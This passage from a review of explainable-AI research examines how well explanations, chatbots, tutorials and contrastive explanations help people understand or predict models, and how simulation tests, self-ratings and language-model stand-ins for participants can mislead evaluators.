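2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer this, using the researchers' notes on each explanation's purpose, method and limits.
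3. If the explanation can't, the chatbot tells the user so and gives the reason. An ICE curve shows what would happen if a feature changed, so its slope doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the current score.
4. It shows an explanation that does answer the question, in this case a feature importance chart, and tells the user why it is suitable.

A language model interprets the questions and words the replies, but ordinary programs compute the explanations, which lowers the risk of invented figures.

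The researchers tested the system online with 316 people. Each person saw either feature importance charts or ICE curves for two sample applicants. Some saw only the explanation and a short note about it. Others used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the rest used the full system. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant.

The researchers then removed the chatbot and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants, whose explanations were on the screen. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanations. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

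| Questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and fitting explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, inside the scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, outside the scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, outside the scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On questions inside the scope of the ICE curves, people who had used the full system scored 13.4 percentage points higher than people who saw only the explanation. For both types of explanation, the full system was not significantly better than stated limits on questions inside the scope. On questions outside the scope, both kinds of chatbot helped significantly, and the full system helped significantly more.

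Two of the overall figures for feature importance don't match the separate results for questions inside and outside the scope. With four questions inside and six outside, those results imply overall figures of 44.3% for the explanation alone and 71.6% for the full system. The gain is about 27 points with either set of figures.

The full system raised accuracy inside the scope for both types of explanation, which suggests that it did more than make people readier to answer "cannot tell". If the chatbots had done only that, overall accuracy could still have risen, because someone who answered "cannot tell" to everything would have scored 60%, but accuracy inside the scope would have fallen.

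It is less clear which part of the system helped. No group received fitting explanations without the stated limits, so the experiment can't show whether the limits add anything to fitting explanations. The interviews suggest that they do, but only nine people took part. The researchers also didn't measure what people believed before using the chatbot. Some may have learned the limits before forming any wrong belief, which is probably easier than giving one up.

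The experiment tested whether people understood the explanation but did not test whether they could predict the model's output. A person could answer every question correctly by knowing what each chart covers, without being able to predict the next applicant's score.

### Whether dialogue helps people predict the model

A study that did use a simulation task found that dialogue helped. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues recruited 200 people to learn how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants first judged 10 cases without help. They then worked through 10 more, guessing each answer before seeing the model's answer and the explanations. After each one, they predicted the model's answer for a slightly altered version of the case. At the end, they predicted the model's answers for the original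 10 cases without explanations.

Both groups had access to the same kinds of explanation. One group received them all in a written report, while the other clicked on questions, such as what would happen if one attribute changed, and got the answers in a chat window.

The dialogue group predicted the model's decisions better at the end (p = 0.004), though the groups had not differed significantly at the start. Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions during the learning stage, their self-reported understanding or their confidence.

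This result is less secure than it looks from the p-value, because Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people. They had added a meaningless attribute, work-life balance, and excluded anyone who gave it as a reason for their final predictions. Those people may have been careless, or they may have tried and failed to learn which attributes the model used. Excluding them could distort the comparison if one form of explanation led to more such failures than the other.

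Within the dialogue group, people who asked more questions about particular attributes predicted the model's decisions better, with a correlation of 0.51. This doesn't show that the questions helped, since more motivated participants may both ask more and learn more.

A smaller pilot study, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), found no advantage for a chatbot. Its 42 participants worked with a model that predicted bicycle rentals and was transparent by design. They all saw plots of how each feature contributed to the model's predictions. One group could ask a chatbot about the plots, while the other could consult a fixed set of written questions and answers.

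After losing access to this help, the chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the other group 47% (p = 0.63). Guessing would have given 20%. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but their figures are compatible with the chatbot having any effect from lowering scores by about 9 percentage points to raising them by about 15.

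Participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and had a correct explanation, a tutorial, 16 practice cases with feedback and some form of help. They still got about half of the questions about the model wrong.

The two studies' results may differ because each compared dialogue with something different. The report in Mindlin and colleagues' study presented everything at once, whereas people given written answers in the other study could choose what to read. Dialogue may therefore help because users read one thing at a time, in an order they choose, and not because of the conversation itself. The dialogue group in the first study never typed their own questions.

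How well a chatbot follows a conversation affects whether people can get information from it. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people two chatbots that drew on the same explanations of a diabetes model. The older one often misinterpreted follow-up questions, for example by mistaking what "it" referred to. The newer one used a language model to interpret them. People answered 59.0% of the questions correctly with the older chatbot and 92.1% with the newer one, and their average chat time fell from 7.4 to 5.8 minutes. But they could use the chatbot while they answered, so the experiment measured how well they could look things up, not what they had learned.

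### Tutorials and practice

Baer and colleagues' experiment showed that practice with feedback doesn't guarantee learning, even when the heatmaps are fully correct. A tutorial can give users more direction by stating the pattern or by choosing the practice cases.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested tutorials using reviews of Chicago hotels. Half the reviews were genuine, and the rest were written by people who had only imagined a stay. A linear model classified the reviews as genuine or fake with 86% accuracy, based on the words they contained. The word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

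In the first of three experiments, each with 480 people, some participants read a list of guidelines, such as that genuine reviews contain more concrete detail about the room and its location. Others worked through 10 example reviews. They guessed whether each was genuine, then saw the right answer and the model's answer, with the most important words coloured to show which answer they supported. The researchers chose the examples in one of three ways: at random, to cover as many important words as possible, or to repeat important words at intervals. Another group received both the guidelines and examples chosen to repeat important words.

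Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy was about 60% after the tutorials, and only the guidelines and the random examples led to significantly higher accuracy than no training. Carefully chosen examples did no better than random ones.

These scores measure how well people spotted fake reviews, not how well they predicted the model, but they set an upper limit on how well people could have predicted it. If a person is right on 60% of reviews and the model is right on 86%, the two must disagree on at least 26%. On average, then, participants can't have matched the model on more than about 74% of reviews.

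In interviews with 16 students, Lai and colleagues found a likely reason for the small gains. All 12 who had seen examples were confused about why the words were highlighted. Some memorised a few words, such as "Chicago", without knowing what made them suspicious. The tutorial had taught them which words the model used, but they needed to know why those words were suspicious if they were to remember them or apply the idea to new ones.

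In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and accuracy rose to about 70% when coloured highlights stayed on the screen during the test. In the third, everyone saw highlights during the test, but only some people took a tutorial first. The tutorial improved accuracy, so it helped people use the highlights.

### Explanations optimised for teaching

Designers can also adjust the explanation itself so that it teaches better. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, did this automatically, using a second neural network as the student. The student learns to imitate the original model by reducing the total

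mismatch with the model's answers + β × mismatch with the model's explanations

where *β* sets how much the explanations count. After each step, the program adjusts how it produces the explanations, so that the student will better predict the model on new examples for which it has no explanation. The original model stays the same throughout.

On film reviews, a student trained on 500 examples matched the model's answers 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best existing method and 91.5% with the optimised explanations. The gains were smaller on images, where a student trained on 9,000 examples reached 85.2% without explanations, 85.9% with the best existing method and 86.0% with optimised explanations.

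Nobody has shown that these explanations teach people. A neural network can compare hundreds of explanations number by number, which people can't do. Fernandes and colleagues did ask three volunteers to rank heatmaps by how closely they resembled the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision. The optimised heatmaps ranked first, which is evidence that they are plausible, but not that they are correct or that people learn from them.

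### Contrasting the answer with a likely alternative

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing the model's answer over another one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations improve people's skill at a task. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters.

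One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI chose Pilates for her. An ordinary, one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. In the contrastive explanation, users read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility. To predict the likely human choice, the researchers used a model trained on other people's answers.

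Participants did five cases alone, 14 with whatever support their group received, and another five alone. These are the scores on the last five, adjusted for the scores on the first five:

| Support in the middle stage | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice and a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% |
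| Contrast with the choice people were likely to make | 47% |

Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the likely choice were significantly better than one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), but by less than half a question out of five. Explanations that contrasted it with the participant's own choice were not significantly better. Neither kind of contrast reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with one-sided explanations and 58% or 59% of the time with these contrastive ones.

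The comparison with the group that had no AI is less fair, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but not from that group. This doesn't affect the comparison between types of explanation. The study also measured skill at choosing exercises but didn't test whether people could predict the AI, which was deliberately wrong in some cases.

### Why support might work

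Research on how people revise their beliefs suggests one reason the Explanation Navigator helped. After someone reads the correct information, the wrong belief can remain in memory alongside it. Xuan and colleagues cite studies in which people revised their beliefs more successfully when a text named the mistake, explained why it was wrong and supplied an alternative. The full system both rejects the mistake and supplies an alternative, while a dashboard does only the second and a stated limit only the first. This is consistent with the full system's better results, though it also gave people more information.

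Contrastive explanations may help by directing attention to where the user and the model differ. If so, users should learn more when the alternative is an exercise they were likely to choose than when it is a random one. Scores were 47% with the likely choice and 41% with a random one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Contrastive explanations may also work partly because they are shorter, since they leave out whatever the two options have in common.

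These studies give little support to the idea that asking people to predict before they see the answer could make them notice a gap in their knowledge and read the explanation more carefully. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who chose first and then saw a contrast with their own choice did no better than people who saw a contrast before choosing. People who read Lai and colleagues' guidelines without practising guessing did about as well as those who guessed on 10 examples. Mindlin and colleagues had both groups guess first, so guessing can't explain the difference between the groups.

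Feedback should help because it lets people test a hypothesis. Someone who thinks high wind reduces a model's estimate of bicycle rentals will find out they are wrong when the estimate goes up. But none of these experiments withheld feedback from one group while keeping the explanations and practice the same, so they can't show how much feedback contributes.

### Time costs and tests at fixed correctness

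Support takes time, but better support doesn't always take much longer. In the Explanation Navigator experiment, people with only the explanation finished the whole study in 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 minutes for those with stated limits and 16.2 for those with the full system. People with the full system took half a minute longer than those with stated limits, and their overall accuracy was about 15 points higher for feature importance and 23 points higher for ICE curves. Some of the gain from explanation alone to stated limits may reflect the extra time people spent on the material.

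Lai and colleagues' guidelines were the quickest form of support. Participants had to spend only 30 seconds on them, while the 10 examples required at least 100 seconds plus the time to read and judge each review. Mindlin and colleagues report a median of 26 minutes for their whole study but not for each group, so how much time dialogue added is unknown.

To find out what support adds to a correct explanation, researchers would have to give everyone the same explanation, of known correctness, and vary only the support. These studies meet that condition to different degrees:

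| Support | Same explanations in the groups compared? | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | Yes | Understanding of the explanation |
| Stated limits and a fitting explanation | No, the support added others | Understanding of the explanation |
| Dialogue instead of a report | Same kinds available, correctness not measured | Prediction of the model |
| Chatbot instead of written answers | Yes, and correct by design | Knowledge of the model |
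| Tutorial before highlights | Yes, and exact for the linear model | Spotting fake reviews |
| Contrastive explanation | No | Choosing exercises |
| Explanation optimised for teaching | No | Prediction by a neural network |

Contrastive and optimised explanations change what the explanation contains, so their correctness may change too, and no study has tested either with correctness held fixed. Practice hasn't been tested this way either, because Baer and colleagues gave every group the same number of trials. They also didn't compare people who had been told to look at the shape under the colour with people who hadn't. Kruschel and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of help with correctness held fixed, but they compared two kinds of help and had no group without any.

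## How understanding is tested and where the tests mislead

The most direct evidence about understanding in the studies so far comes from forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. Researchers either show people an explanation of the case they are predicting, or have them study explained cases first and then predict new ones without explanations. A high score in the first version may show only that people can read the explanation.

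### Explanations that give away the answer

In one common test, people see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output with the explanation still visible. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described this test, and researchers still use it, as in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that many explanations make the prediction trivial. LIME, for example, supplies a predicted probability that usually gives away the model's answer.

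Even an attribution that doesn't state the answer can reveal it. Take the second lending rule from earlier, 3a(2 − a) − 2b, which accepts anyone with a score above 0. The correct attributions add up to the score:

| Credit | Missed payments | Attributions | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 | +2.25 and 0 | 2.25 | Accept |
| $10,000 | 1 | +3 and −2 | 1 | Accept |
| $20,000 | 1 | 0 and −2 | −2 | Reject |
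| $30,000 | 0 | −9 and 0 | −9 | Reject |

Someone who adds the two attributions and checks whether the sum is positive will correctly predict the decision for every applicant. The same procedure would work for 3a − 2b, or for any other rule whose attributions add up to the score, so a perfect result doesn't show that the person knows anything about this rule. To predict decisions without the attributions, they would need to know that credit raises the score up to $10,000 and lowers it after that. People who added up signed attributions in the study by Rawshan and colleagues may also have been able to predict decisions without knowing the model's rule.

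An explanation leaks if it gives away the model's answer by itself. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) detects this by giving a language model only the explanation and checking whether it can predict the answer. By this measure, about 85% and 97% of the human-written explanations for two standard datasets leaked. A good explanation can leak, because a good reason often points to its conclusion, but leakage makes a high score on a test of understanding hard to interpret.

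The paper corrects for this by calculating the average gain in prediction accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then giving the two groups equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy rises by 40 percentage points on those and falls by 5 on the other 10. The ordinary average is a gain of 35.5 points, and the adjusted average is 17.5. The adjustment stops the leaking explanations from dominating the average because of their number, but they still get half the weight.

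Visible explanations don't have to leak. The heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment stayed on the screen during the test without revealing the class.

### Withheld explanations and memory

In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, participants predicted a model's answers without seeing explanations for the cases they were predicting. They first studied 16 cases with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for new cases. Next, they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the model's answers for the same new cases again. The model was right on half of the new cases, so participants could not succeed by always giving the true answer.

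In a separate counterfactual test, participants saw a case with the model's answer and predicted its answer for a slightly altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original case, then with one. This test is easier to run than Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, in which people have to find the change themselves. Participants can still see the explanation while they predict, but it explains the original case rather than the altered one.

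The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, and they worked with models that classified film reviews or incomes. Besides LIME, the study tested Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer, and a prototype method, which shows a similar known case. A decision boundary method listed changes that would flip the answer, and a composite combined all four. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

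| Explanation | Forward test, explanation withheld | Counterfactual test, explanation of the original visible |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of the ten comparisons, only the prototype's gain of 9.5 points was statistically significant (p = 0.032). With that many comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if no explanation helped. When the researchers combined the two tests on the income data, LIME showed a clearer gain of 11.3 points (p = 0.014). No group repeated the tests without explanations, so some of the gains may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

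Four of the five methods did better in the counterfactual test than in the forward test. One possible reason is that participants in the forward test could not look back at the 16 cases, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. A low score on a test that withholds earlier cases can therefore mean that people never learned the rule or that they forgot it. An explanation of one decision may also be more useful for predicting the model's decision on a slightly altered version of that case than on an unrelated case.

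### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Shapley values produce a similar illusion about AI models.

The model used 100 decision trees and seven features to estimate the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red shading on features that raised the estimated risk and blue on those that lowered it. They could also call up other requests or invent one and see the result. Forty people took part with a researcher present and 107 online.

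After exploring the table for up to 10 minutes, participants wrote down how the model worked. They then answered eight questions about its predictions for new requests, without seeing explanations for those predictions, and then saw their scores. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online group also rated it before seeing any explanations.

| Stage | With a researcher present | Online |
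|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants got only 2.85 of the eight questions right with a researcher present and 2.66 online, when guessing would give 1.86. The online group's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed while they described the model and answered the questions, so taking the test did not make them notice how little they could predict. Their ratings fell only when they saw their results. Those with a researcher present lowered their ratings after writing their descriptions, perhaps because they made more effort. They spent nearly 11 minutes on the descriptions, compared with under 7 online.

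Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the false confidence arose. When an effect surprised them, they looked for a story they could remember, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and sometimes missed another feature that also mattered.

The fall in ratings is good evidence that people had expected to do better, but weaker evidence that their first ratings were wrong. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others, and someone could know that without being able to place a borrower's risk in the right one of five ranges. Participants' answers were also closer to the model's than guesses would have been. The study shows that the explanations made people feel they understood more, but it can't show whether people learned anything from them, because everyone who took the test had already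 seen explanations.

### Predicting the model and making decisions

If ratings are unreliable, a prediction test could replace them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether such a test shows how well an explanation works when people make real decisions.

One study used a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation for each of 24 plates and predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with one kind of explanation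 in the first half of the session and the other kind in the second.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the plates** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
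| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test did not show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates, which was the difference that mattered most for decisions. The ratings were even more misleading, because people who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the similar plates, while people who judged the food preferred the ingredient lists, which left them more likely to accept wrong advice. Hase and Bansal similarly found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly, and Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, warn against relying heavily on surveys that collect such ratings.

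Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks demand different amounts of effort. People must study an AI's explanation to predict what it will decide, but when making their own decisions they can ignore the explanation and follow the advice. In a further study, 11 people judged plates while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

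These experiments show that a prediction score measures what people can do when a task makes them attend to an explanation, which may be more than they do at work. They don't show that forward simulation is a bad test of understanding. Someone can catch an AI's mistake about a dessert because they know about desserts, without being able to predict the AI. Overall accuracy on the plates also didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, which is what the prediction test would suggest.

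### Language models in place of participants

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of the people, a method called automated simulatability. The language model, or simulator, receives information about another model, along with some of that model's answers and explanations, and then predicts the other model's answers to new cases. If better explanations lead to better predictions, the researchers conclude that the explanations are useful.

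In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two ways for simulators to score well without learning from the explanations. Their simulators predicted the outputs of classifiers that sorted short texts, for instance by assigning biographies to professions. The explanations were word attributions, written reasons or lists of concepts the classifier used, and the simulators received no explanations of the test cases.

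A simulator can use what it already knows about the task. The researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was right on about half of them, and always naming the true category would therefore score about 50%. But simulators that saw only a description of the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct answers, they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes to reach 70%. Some texts probably misled the simulator and the classifier in the same way. Balancing the classifier's right and wrong answers therefore isn't enough to remove the influence of prior knowledge.

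Explanations raised scores only slightly for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference. In one set of biographies, a sensible explanation linked dentists to "teeth" and "dentistry", while a poor one listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that category. Both explanation methods scored an average of 0.712 on that set. Explanations helped more on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge was less useful. Poché and colleagues note that these results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations.

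One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that a simulator can't answer from the names alone. But this rewards explanations that leak the names. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only gives the real name of the category, for example by associating "Class 0" with "surgeon". The simulator can then identify the surgeons itself and answer "Class 0" each time. This explanation contains nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it outscored all the real concept-based methods. Removing the word "surgeon" would not prevent the leak, because a description such as "performs operations" reveals the same category.

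The simulators had no more than 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so the results may not hold for larger models. A more capable simulator might use the explanations better, but it would also have more knowledge of the task.

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between a language model's ratings of explanations and human ratings. This supports using the model to estimate what people will like, but human ratings are a poor guide to what people understand. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines whether 14 models rank explanations as participants did in five human studies, and finds that agreement varies by model and task. Researchers would therefore need human results for a similar task before relying on a particular model to simulate participants.

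### Models that explain their own answers

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these self-explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. An observer saw a model's answer, both with and without the self-explanation, and predicted the model's answer to a similar question with one or two details changed.

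The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises observers' accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. The measure subtracts what observers could predict without the explanation, so their prior knowledge can't produce a gain by itself. This avoids one of the problems that Poché and colleagues found.

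Roughly 5–15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to how the first one reached its answer.

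All five observers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show what people learn from self-explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included people, and its results suggest that the type of observer matters. The 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and then predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

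With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but the gain is small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped mainly when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

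Language models that took a similar test gained far more from explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. In this study, replacing people with language models would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped.

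### What a sound test needs

Better studies with people are the obvious alternative, but many existing ones have serious gaps. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI with user studies. They report that most studies fell short on reproducibility and on comparisons with a baseline or with placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings were little like those in real use. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, like the control heatmaps Colin and colleagues used.

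Some participants should see the same cases and model answers as the others, but without explanations. Without this group, researchers can't tell how much people learned from the explanations and how much they learned from watching the model. A placebo group would also show whether explanations help for reasons unrelated to their content.

The test should use new cases on which plausible rules disagree. For the lender, these would include applicants with $20,000 of credit, because the rules 3a(2 − a) − 2b and 3a − 2b disagree about them but agree about everyone with $10,000.

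At least one condition should withhold the explanations of these new cases. Researchers could leave the earlier examples and their explanations on the screen. Participants would still have to work out a rule from them, but a poor score would be less likely to mean that they had forgotten them.

Participants should also state the rule in their own words, since some people in the experiment by Baer and colleagues could predict the classifier's decisions but not describe the rule. Scoring these descriptions by whether they mention the right feature can overstate how well people understand the rule. Researchers could instead apply each person's rule to the test cases and count how often it matches the model's answer. The mismatches would show what the person had missed.

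Together, these measures can distinguish people who would look alike on a single test:

| How the person answers | Explanation visible | Explanation withheld | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the rule | Accurate | Accurate | Correct |
| Reads the answer off the explanation | Accurate | Near chance | Wrong or missing |
| Compares new cases with remembered ones | Often accurate | Accurate only on familiar kinds of case | Wrong or missing |
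| Relies on knowledge of the task | Accurate where the model is right | Accurate where the model is right | Describes the task, not the model |

Prior knowledge is the hardest of these to control without making the test unrealistic. Researchers can invent a task, as Baer and colleagues did, or rename familiar features, as Chen and colleagues did with age and education. But Pičulin and colleagues want studies to resemble real use more closely, and a doctor reading a scan can't set aside what they know about tumours. With a real task, researchers can choose cases where the model's output differs from what an expert would expect, and check whether experts who saw explanations predict the model's output in those cases better than experts who didn't.
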